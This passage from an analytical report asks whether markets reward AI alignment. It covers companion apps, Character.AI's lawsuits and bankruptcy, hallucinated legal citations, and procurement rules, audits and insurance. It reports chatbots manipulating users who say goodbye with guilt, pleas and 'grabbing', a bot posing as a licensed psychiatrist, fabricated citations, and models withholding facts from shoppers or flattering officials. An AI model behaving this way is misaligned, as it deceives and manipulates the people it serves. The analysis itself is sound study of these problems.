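| Surprise: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times must refer to the number of messages, because manipulative replies increased time spent chatting only about sixfold, a gain of 82 seconds. People who stayed were curious or angry, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of the participants said again that they were leaving.

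The hook didn't depend on an established relationship either. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. People who got the hook were more curious about what the companion would say next than people who got an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more.

Pleas and grabbing made people much more likely to say they would quit or warn others about the app. The hook kept people longest and had no detectable effect on either intention. A market could therefore punish crude manipulation and reward subtle manipulation. But participants rated their intention to quit while imagining that they used the app, and nobody checked whether real users left. The experiment's ordinary goodbye was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the hook look better by comparison.

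Manipulative replies to goodbyes probably add little to the time people spend on companion apps. In three sets of chat logs that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. If 12% do and 37% of the replies are manipulative, then about 4% of conversations contain a manipulative reply. Even if each of those replies added the full 82 seconds, the average conversation would be less than four seconds longer. The effect would be larger for heavy users, since people said goodbye in more than half of very long conversations, but it still couldn't explain two hours of use a day.

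The hook made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while pleas and grabbing, which put people off most, made up about a third. A developer tuning goodbyes for profit would have done nearly the reverse, so many of these replies may be a by-product of models playing needy characters. Manipulative goodbyes also don't seem necessary for commercial success. Chai gave the fewest of the five apps that used them, and it reports more revenue than Character.AI.

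### Whether companions help lonely people

Users clearly like warm companions. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users described something like grief, as some ChatGPT users later did when they lost access to GPT-4o. Their distress shows how attached they were, but not whether the attachment was good for them.

There is some evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and less lonely than a control group on at least four of the seven days. They had also underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so their expectations probably don't explain the relief. However, the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, and slightly faster. The experiment is good evidence of relief after a conversation,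 but it doesn't show that the benefit accumulates.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer use in two linked papers. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports a four-week trial with 981 people, who received $100 for completing it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

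By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely (coefficient −0.02), but they also socialized slightly less (−0.02) and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the season had caused the changes in loneliness and socializing.

People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and to have more trouble controlling their use. They chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way around.

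The second paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), added an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. According to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*, OpenAI later estimated that over a million of ChatGPT's weekly users, slightly more than one in a thousand, had formed strong emotional attachments to it.

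*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness among companion chatbot users. It did find an indirect link, in that people who chatted longer were more likely to have a problematic habit, and people with such a habit were lonelier. The researchers called one of the two groups with the most problematic use "fulfilled dependent users". Someone can apparently be satisfied with a companion and still have an unhealthy habit, so satisfaction is a poor guide to harm.

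Newer work gives more reason for concern. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal study, found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This fits the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who used a sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions. A longitudinal study can show that companion use came before the decline, but something else, such as worsening depression, may have caused both.

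Teenagers have described benefits that loneliness scales wouldn't measure. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* describes an analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official online community. Some used familiar characters for comfort or a pep talk before a math test, and one wrote a three-book saga by chatting with characters. Members of a fan community are probably unusually enthusiastic, but their accounts show that teenagers don't always use companions as a substitute for friends.

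None of this research directly tests whether tuning a companion for engagement harms people. The MIT trial's comparison of an engaging voice with a neutral one comes closest, and users of the engaging voice did not clearly fare worse. But the researchers had only made that voice more expressive and hadn't trained it on which replies kept people talking.

### Lawsuits and new rules

The strongest pressure on these companies has come from outside the market. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reported five settled cases. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the chatbots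 had caused the harm.

States have brought their own cases. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Kentucky's attorney general accused Character.AI in January of preying on children. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number. Character.AI hoped to use its bankruptcy to settle the remaining claims together, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

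OpenAI faces similar claims over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued the company that August, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, and other families have since sued.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, linked the decision to litigation and regulatory pressure. The company first limited minors to two hours of these chats a day, then removed their access from late November. They could still use other features, including Stories, which the Kentucky Attorney General criticized in the state's complaint.

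Customers don't seem to have demanded Character.AI's decision to ban minors. In *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, Harrison Dupré reports that the company cited news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. That August, its chief executive had told Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved the app.

Governments have since written rules for companion chatbots in general. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires developers to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have banned unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that provision, so the law mostly doesn't restrict how developers tune chatbots for engagement.

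In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they protect minors. Such an order gathers information and doesn't by itself accuse a company of breaking the law.

China has gone further toward regulating attachment. Its rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, its internet regulator told developers not to make dependence a design goal and to remind users to pause after two continuous hours. For comparison, Character.AI reported average daily use of two hours to the bankruptcy court.

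### What the limits cost Character.AI

In October 2025, eWeek reported that Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* later reported that 2.1 million of the app's 21 million US accounts belonged to registered minors, which makes that share plausible. A year later the company reported 12 million monthly users, fewer than the roughly 18 million that would have remained if all the minors had left.

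Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether the company counted those 12 million before or after it restricted minors. If it counted them afterwards, the app had lost about 6 million more people than the ban can explain, unless many children had lied about their age. Adults had other reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* described a revolt by users over ads, usage limits, guardrails and fewer models to choose from.

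Revenue rose despite the restrictions. Sacra estimated annual revenue at about $30 million in July 2025, less than half the August 2026 rate. Ads accounted for roughly $2 million of the $2.8 million increase in monthly revenue, and subscriptions apparently grew too. Minors may never have paid much. Nobody can tell what the company would have earned without the ban, but nothing indicates that the ban caused a large loss.

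Legal trouble probably did more damage to Character.AI by scaring off investors. Finance.ua reported that the company approached 28 potential partners and got one offer, which proved unworkable. Still, the others might have declined because of the computing costs alone. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company described its business in filings as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

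Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026 it agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the total above $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a technology license, and that the app's buyer would not receive minors' accounts. A judge still had to approve both sales, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

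The legal penalty also came late. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. By the time of the bankruptcy, Character.AI estimated its assets at no more than $100 million. Askell and her co-authors had warned that liability is a weak deterrent when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. The remaining plaintiffs may not be fully compensated unless they can recover money from Google.

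### Serving a preference or rewarding misalignment

An adult who wants an affectionate fictional character, knows it is software and enjoys talking to it is getting what they want. The model isn't misaligned just because other people may find this sad. Much of what companion apps sell is probably of this kind.

A model that tries to keep someone talking after they say goodbye acts against that person's wishes, and the experiments suggest the person doesn't enjoy the extra time. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed psychiatrist is misaligned even if the user finds it comforting. Dependence is harder to judge, because people may value a companion today and later regret the friendships they neglected. Subscription figures don't show which customers will regret the time. A child's wish to keep chatting is even weaker evidence of alignment, since the child's parents may reasonably want something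 else.

This market seems mainly to serve a preference that many outsiders dislike, and seems to do little to penalize the misalignment that comes with it. Character.AI's users protested when they thought the product had become worse, but they objected to its guardrails as well as its ads.

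## What businesses pay for when they buy reliability

A business that uses a model to answer refund questions is better placed to reward honesty than someone chatting with a companion chatbot. The business can test several models before buying, using questions whose answers it already knows. After buying, it sees complaints and corrections from thousands of similar tasks, and it pays for some of the mistakes itself.

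When errors are rare, it takes many similar tasks to tell which model is more reliable. If one model makes four errors in 100 tasks and another makes one, the difference could easily be luck. If the counts are 20 and 5 in 500 tasks, luck is a poor explanation. Few casual users ask 500 similar questions, and fewer check the answers.

### When caution is worth paying for

Suppose the business has 100 questions and each correct answer is worth $5. Model A answers them all and gets 4 wrong. Model B passes 10 to staff, who cost $10 per question and make no mistakes, and gets 1 of the other 90 wrong. The two models cost the same to run.

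| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, including by staff | 96 | 99 |
| Value of those answers | $480 | $495 |
| Cost of staff | $0 | $100 |
| Result if each error costs $200 | −$320 | $195 |
| Result if each error costs $5 | $460 | $390 |

Model B is the better purchase if an error costs more than about $28. Below that, the three errors it avoids would cost less than the staff time. So two firms with the same information about the models could sensibly choose different ones.

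A firm can use the same prices to decide when the model should answer a question. If an error costs c dollars and the model has probability p of being right, answering is worth 5p − c(1 − p) on average. Passing the question to staff is worth 5 − 10, or −$5. The model should therefore answer only if p is above (c − 5)/(c + 5), which is about 95% when an error costs $200 and zero when it costs $5. Kalai and colleagues wanted benchmarks to state this kind of confidence threshold, but here the firm's own costs determine it.

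Model B is valuable only because it hands over the questions it is likely to get wrong. If it had A's 4% error rate and handed over 10 questions at random, it would avoid less than half an error on average. If each error cost $200, the firm would lose about $338, slightly more than with A. A firm that calculates its losses this way rewards calibration and loses money on a model that hands over questions without picking out the likely errors.

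In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) generalized this calculation. A firm puts a dollar price on errors, delays and abstentions, adds the cost of running the model, and picks the model with the lowest total. They used this method to compare reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with quicker models on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting cost the firm nothing, the reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to about $10.

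They concluded that firms should usually buy the most powerful model available. Buying this way mainly rewards capability, because a more capable model makes fewer errors whether or not it flags the ones it still makes.

Their experiments with cascades come closer to showing a reward for honesty. In a cascade, a smaller model answers when it is confident and passes other questions to a larger one. The larger model alone was typically better value than a cascade, even when an error cost only 10 cents. But a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger model for error costs up to $10,000, although Llama did comparatively poorly by itself. A cascade's performance depends heavily on how well it can measure the first model's uncertainty, so a weaker model can be worth buying if its uncertainty helps predict its errors.

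A firm's price of error can be much lower than the harm an error does. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson's calculation gives $333 (they also state a figure of about $1,000, which the calculation doesn't support). They multiplied a $500,000 malpractice payout by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which is 1 in 1,500 by their figures. The other 1,499 errors add nothing to the estimate, though some would badly hurt a patient. A clinic that used this estimate to choose a model would choose a less cautious one than its patients would want.

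### Who has paid for invented answers

Documented cases give some idea of what errors have cost. The best-known involved a small sum. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the discount within 90 days, but another page on the site ruled out claims after travel.

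In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The reasoning would still apply to one that did, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

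Moffatt pursued the claim for over a year. If only one misled customer in 50 did the same, awards of this size would cost a company about C$16 per wrong answer, which is too little to make model B worth buying in the example above. Bad publicity could raise the cost a great deal, but a company can't predict whether it will get any.

Deloitte Australia reviewed an automated system that penalizes welfare recipients, and its report for the Australian government cited academic papers that didn't exist. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

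Deloitte (2025) apologized in a letter to the department and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The letter didn't mention AI, and the firm did not respond when asked whether AI had generated the errors, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The refund gives consulting firms a reason to check their reports, but they can do that by having someone read the footnotes, without buying a more honest model.

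Courts have produced the longest record. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the total as 2,334 on November 23, 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't try to cover every fake citation and includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was used.

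Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The median sum was $3,000 among the lawyer entries that listed one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found it unsurprising that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools. A developer loses little business if these users leave after a tool fails them.

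A lawyer's failure to check citations can also harm the client. In one New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist, and the lawyer kept filing fake citations after the court challenged him. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later made the lawyer pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

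In all these cases the losses fell on the organization or person using the tool, or on that user's clients. The records don't show a model's developer bearing any of them. The errors would hurt developers only if buyers blamed the model and spent their money elsewhere. The court database gives buyers little help in deciding which model to blame, because Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers.

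ChatGPT was the most common name, which may reflect how many people use it. Some entries named products sold specially to lawyers, but users of those products still need to check the answers. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they looked up sources before answering.

The number of court cases has started to fall. Robert reported 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, but the counts also depend on how many people use AI in filings and how often courts notice invented citations. Even if models now invent fewer citations, that may be because developers pursued accuracy in general, not because of what lawyers bought.

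### What executives say they want

Researchers can ask buyers directly about their reasons in surveys, but the answers are often vague. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies. All three authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. The executives came from a survey vendor's database, so they weren't a random sample and may have been unusually advanced in their use of AI.

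In the survey, 65% of respondents preferred established software suppliers when these offered a suitable product, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. An executive who cites trust might mean that the product's answers are usually right, or only that the supplier, such as Microsoft, already stores the company's email. Wang and colleagues treat a company's willingness to have an AI lab host its models as a sign of trust, but this kind of trust is largely about data security.

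The answer closest to an alignment property was about reasoning models. Fifty-four percent of respondents said these models had sped up adoption, and their reasons included greater trust through accuracy and explainability. But someone who values accuracy could still be irritated by a model that abstains.

### What firms buy

Purchasing records suggest that businesses will pay extra for a better model, up to a point. *State of AI* (2026) studied data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can send requests to many models. It found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, and concluded that expensive models keep their customers where the stakes are high. However, this compares different models, and the expensive ones were often better, which would make buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

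OpenRouter's customers later moved toward cheaper models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), closed models, which only their owners can distribute, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs handled 23% of traffic. The two shares don't cover quite the same models. Use of the four labs' models had still grown, but most of the new traffic went to other models.

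Lindy, an American startup, spent more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reported that Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, which was "10x cheaper". Lindy said it switched because of cost. It may well have tested DeepSeek's error rate first, but at that discount it could have accepted some extra errors and still saved money.

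Most firms have cut costs less drastically. Ramp, a corporate card provider that tracks its customers' AI spending, reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Claude Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month. Ramp considered it the best model on the market, but it was also Anthropic's most expensive. A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41% from March. Some firms had made cheaper models the default for all employees. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open models, so most were buying cheaper models from the same American companies.

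A low price per token can be a false economy. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, calculated the cost of a completed task by adding $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time, for every failed attempt. If each attempt costs k dollars and succeeds with probability p, the cost is:

(k + 17(1 − p)) / p

For Claude Opus 4.8, with k at $0.60 and p at 90%, this comes to $2.56. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, with k at about $0.13 and p at 75%, it comes to $5.83, so Muse Spark would cost more than twice as much to use despite its lower k. At those success rates, Opus is the better purchase if a failure costs more than about $2.24.

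Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, assumed the success rates, so the calculation shows why a firm might pay for reliability but not whether Opus provides it. The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure and tries again. It therefore gives the same $17 cost for a model that reports it couldn't finish and a model that confidently submits fabricated work. In practice, the fabricated work may reach a customer, and honesty would save the firm money in those cases.

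Firms that discovered such a difference could switch providers. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of the businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that about 4% of each company's business customers cancel each month, or almost 40% over a year if the rate held. Wang and colleagues found that switching costs were rising among very large companies, which may make them slower to leave.

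A cancellation doesn't show why the customer left, though, and nobody seems to have compared Ramp's records with hallucination rates such as those from AA-Omniscience. So we can't tell whether firms pay more for a model that hallucinates less.

### Whether predictability drives purchases

In an undated article apparently from around the start of 2026, VentureBeat claimed that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business spending because Claude was more predictable, and that this predictability came from safety work. Its main evidence was an executive who disliked how GPT-5.2's writing had changed, testimonials from Anthropic's customers, and the two companies' safety documents. One testimonial did concern alignment. The software company GitLab had found that Claude stood out for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors".

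If customers mainly valued predictability, they should be reluctant to replace a version that works. Wang and colleagues found this reluctance more clearly among OpenAI's customers, who often kept older models because they "work well enough". Among Anthropic's customers, 75% were already using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its latest models at the time. Executives who used Anthropic for programming and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability as the reason. Predictability could still explain the upgrades if customers switched readily because Claude's behavior changed so little between versions.

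Many firms evidently put up with an erratic service if they wanted the model enough. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic gained business customers in April 2026, around the time users were complaining of frequent outages, usage limits and worse results. Some of those complaints may have come too late to affect April's purchases, but Anthropic's customer base was still growing in August.

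Some businesses may buy AI without closely comparing models. In *What drives AI adoption?*, Ramp found that the best predictor of whether a business paid for AI at all was who had funded the business. Among venture-backed companies, 80% paid for AI, compared with 45% of those with neither venture capital nor private equity funding. Ramp suggested that investors spread AI tools through directives and group deals, and also choose founders who already use them.

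Predictability could still decide purchases for some kinds of work, such as a fixed process that thousands of employees follow. But capability, price and business networks explain the available evidence at least as well. A developer could test this by selling an old version of a model alongside a more capable replacement at the same price and seeing which customers stayed with the old one.

### Reliability without honesty

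Much of what engineers call reliability is unrelated to a model's honesty. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which examines companies that host open models, divides the risk of choosing a host into timeouts, badly formatted output, text cut off for length, billing problems, and changes in the model's identity or quality. Only the last could involve honesty. A buyer can easily detect a timeout and switch hosts, so competition should reduce timeouts faster than it reduces false statements.

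Buyers can't infer the quality of answers from the price. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts running the same open model and found that more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not show which hosts' answers were good enough for a particular task. Which hosts were good enough also changed over time, so a firm has to keep testing them to find out.

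A model can also be reliable and wrong. A chatbot that is always available and formats every answer perfectly could still give every customer the same false refund policy. Because the answer is always the same, a firm could find the mistake with one test question, but if it didn't test, the chatbot would mislead everyone who asked.

Firms may not want honesty toward everyone, even when they can measure it. Suppose the manager of an electronics store asks a model whether the store's extended warranty is good value. The manager wants a candid answer, which is that most customers will never make a claim. But when the store puts the same model on its website, the manager would like it to recommend the warranty and leave that fact out.

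The store is satisfied with both answers, but the second leaves its customers worse off. The Air Canada ruling would help a customer who relied on a false statement about the warranty's coverage. It would do much less for someone who heard only true selling points and never learned what the model had omitted. If a developer trained its model to give that information unprompted, shoppers would benefit, but the store would lose warranty sales and might choose a rival's model.

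## Procurement rules, audits and insurance

A buyer who can't see whether a model is honest can make honesty a condition of the sale. This takes a rule, evidence, a check and a penalty. For example, a hospital buying an assistant for its pharmacists might set a rule that at most 1% of answers may contain an invented drug dose. The vendor would supply its own test results as evidence, and the hospital would check them by asking the model 1,000 questions. If the model failed, the hospital would refuse to pay.

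A large penalty does little to deter a vendor that is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a vendor can save $1 million by skipping the work that makes its model honest, and would lose a $5 million contract if caught. Skipping the work is profitable unless the buyer has at least a 20% chance of catching it.

### Federal purchasing

In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Truth-seeking is close to honesty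 and calibration, and it calls for the kind of hedging that seems to lose preference votes.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and his memo is known as M-26-04. It requires new solicitations to include contract terms on both principles, and agencies must ask vendors for at least:

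- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and benchmark scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's instructions for how the model should handle incomplete information, or the model's scores for honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions. The memo also tells agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

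This is mostly a paperwork check. The cards may report how a model behaved in tests, but the vendor usually chooses and runs them, and the memo sets no minimum score. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

A footnote in the memo lets agencies use the same documents to compare bids, if the solicitation says so. This could matter more than the requirement itself. Under a pass/fail requirement, a vendor gains no advantage from offering a far more honest model than one that barely complies. If agencies also scored bids on calibration, the more honest model could win even at a higher price.

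A legal duty to ask for honesty is also different from a market reward for it. An agency that collects model cards because M-26-04 requires them shows only that it follows the rules, and it may stop when the memo expires in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it. If the agency paid extra for a calibrated model because mistakes are expensive, that would show that it values calibration.

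### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, drafted its own clause in March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have let agencies use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it would probably have affected filters and usage rules more than refusals learned in training. It would still have made some appropriate refusals a breach of contract.

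In June, after vendors objected, GSA narrowed the license to the work defined in each contract and the model's commercially available features, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA also deleted the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept the neutrality requirement. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause, issued on September 28, dropped that requirement too. The final clause kept the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, which was in every earlier version. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity.

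Unlike M-26-04, the clause lets the government test a model's behavior directly. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the order. A vendor whose model did badly in the tests could still argue that it made reasonable efforts.

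The clause may also help agencies check whether an agent stayed within its authorized limits. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that systems that work in several steps must give the government a summary of the steps they record. If the record is complete, an agency could use the summary to discover that an agent had opened files without permission.

The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since October 19, 2026, and contracting officers can add it to older contracts. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come. No vendor is publicly known to have won or lost a contract because of the clause or M-26-04, and the government doesn't seem to have published any test results. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*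 (2026), was about which uses the company could forbid.

The Pentagon kept both principles in its October 20 guidance, so a vendor may have to promise neutrality to the Pentagon but not under GSA's clause. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

### Who decides what is neutral

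A buyer can check a model's truthfulness more easily than its neutrality. An official can look up whether a model gave the right date for a treaty. They can't look up the neutral answer to whether affirmative action is fair, so they might mark down answers they disagree with. A vendor that trained its model to satisfy that official would be making it sycophantic toward the government.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported a coalition of contractors' objection that many of them resell or run other companies' models and can't guarantee the neutrality of a model they don't control.

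The final clause relieved several critics of the earlier drafts, but they still had doubts. In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but worried that "ideological content" could become a pretext for rejecting a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still use even the accuracy requirement to pressure vendors, though less easily than before. The Pentagon's guidance has drawn similar criticism. In *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, Lyskawa (2026) reported that officials could apply its broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors.

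### Private standards and contracts

Private buyers can set their own conditions or rely on a certificate from someone else.

| Instrument | What someone checks | Behavior or paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages its AI risks | Paperwork and procedures |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The company's safeguards and its agent's responses in tests | Both |
| Vendor questionnaire | The vendor's written answers | Mostly paperwork |
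| Copyright indemnity | Usually nothing until someone makes a claim | Neither |
| Accuracy term | The share of correct answers in an agreed sample | Behavior |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A certified company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. It may discover through these procedures that its model flatters users, but the standard sets no limit on flattery or hallucination. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have certificates for at least some of their services, so a certificate won't help a buyer choose among them.

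AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing alignment. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the startup, used to work at Anthropic. The standard requires outside testing at least every three months for failures such as hallucinated answers and unsafe tool use. The tests cover the finished product, including its filters, so an agent may pass because its safeguards block the model's bad behavior. That may be enough for a customer, but it is weaker evidence that the developer's alignment training worked.

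Procurement questionnaires often concentrate on data security, and a vendor can fill one in without running any tests. AI developers commonly offer indemnities, or promises to cover a customer's losses, for copyright claims, but they generally don't guarantee accurate answers in their standard terms. A copyright indemnity would not have helped Air Canada when its chatbot misstated the refund policy.

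A contract can include an accuracy term that tests the model's behavior directly. A bank might have its staff check 500 random answers a month, and pay the vendor 10% less if more than 10 are wrong. The vendor would lose the money in about 1% of months if its model had a 1% error rate, and in about 99% if the error rate were 4%. But the contract has to treat "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer. If both count as errors, the vendor has an incentive to make its model guess, which is the same incentive Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI contracts include such a term.

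### Audits required by states

State laws could give buyers evidence that they didn't have to negotiate for. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors.

How useful an audit is to buyers depends on what the auditor examines and how much is published. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own safety plan is checking procedures, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. An auditor who tests whether agents exceed their permissions produces evidence about their behavior, but buyers can't compare two developers unless both publish results from similar tests.

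A register would help buyers identify auditors, but being listed doesn't make an auditor competent or independent. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it. In the market experiment by Dulleck and co-authors, liability improved sellers' conduct much more than reputation did. Making auditors liable for misleading reports might likewise do more than listing them.

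### How insurance could put a price on alignment

An insurer could set premiums according to how a model behaves. If a customer service agent handles 200,000 requests a year and 1 in 10,000 leads to a claim costing $5,000 on average, the insurer can expect 20 claims and $100,000 in payouts. If 60% of premiums go to claims, it would charge about $167,000. A model that caused half as many claims would cost about $83,000 to insure, so the customer could pay up to $83,000 more for that model without spending more overall.

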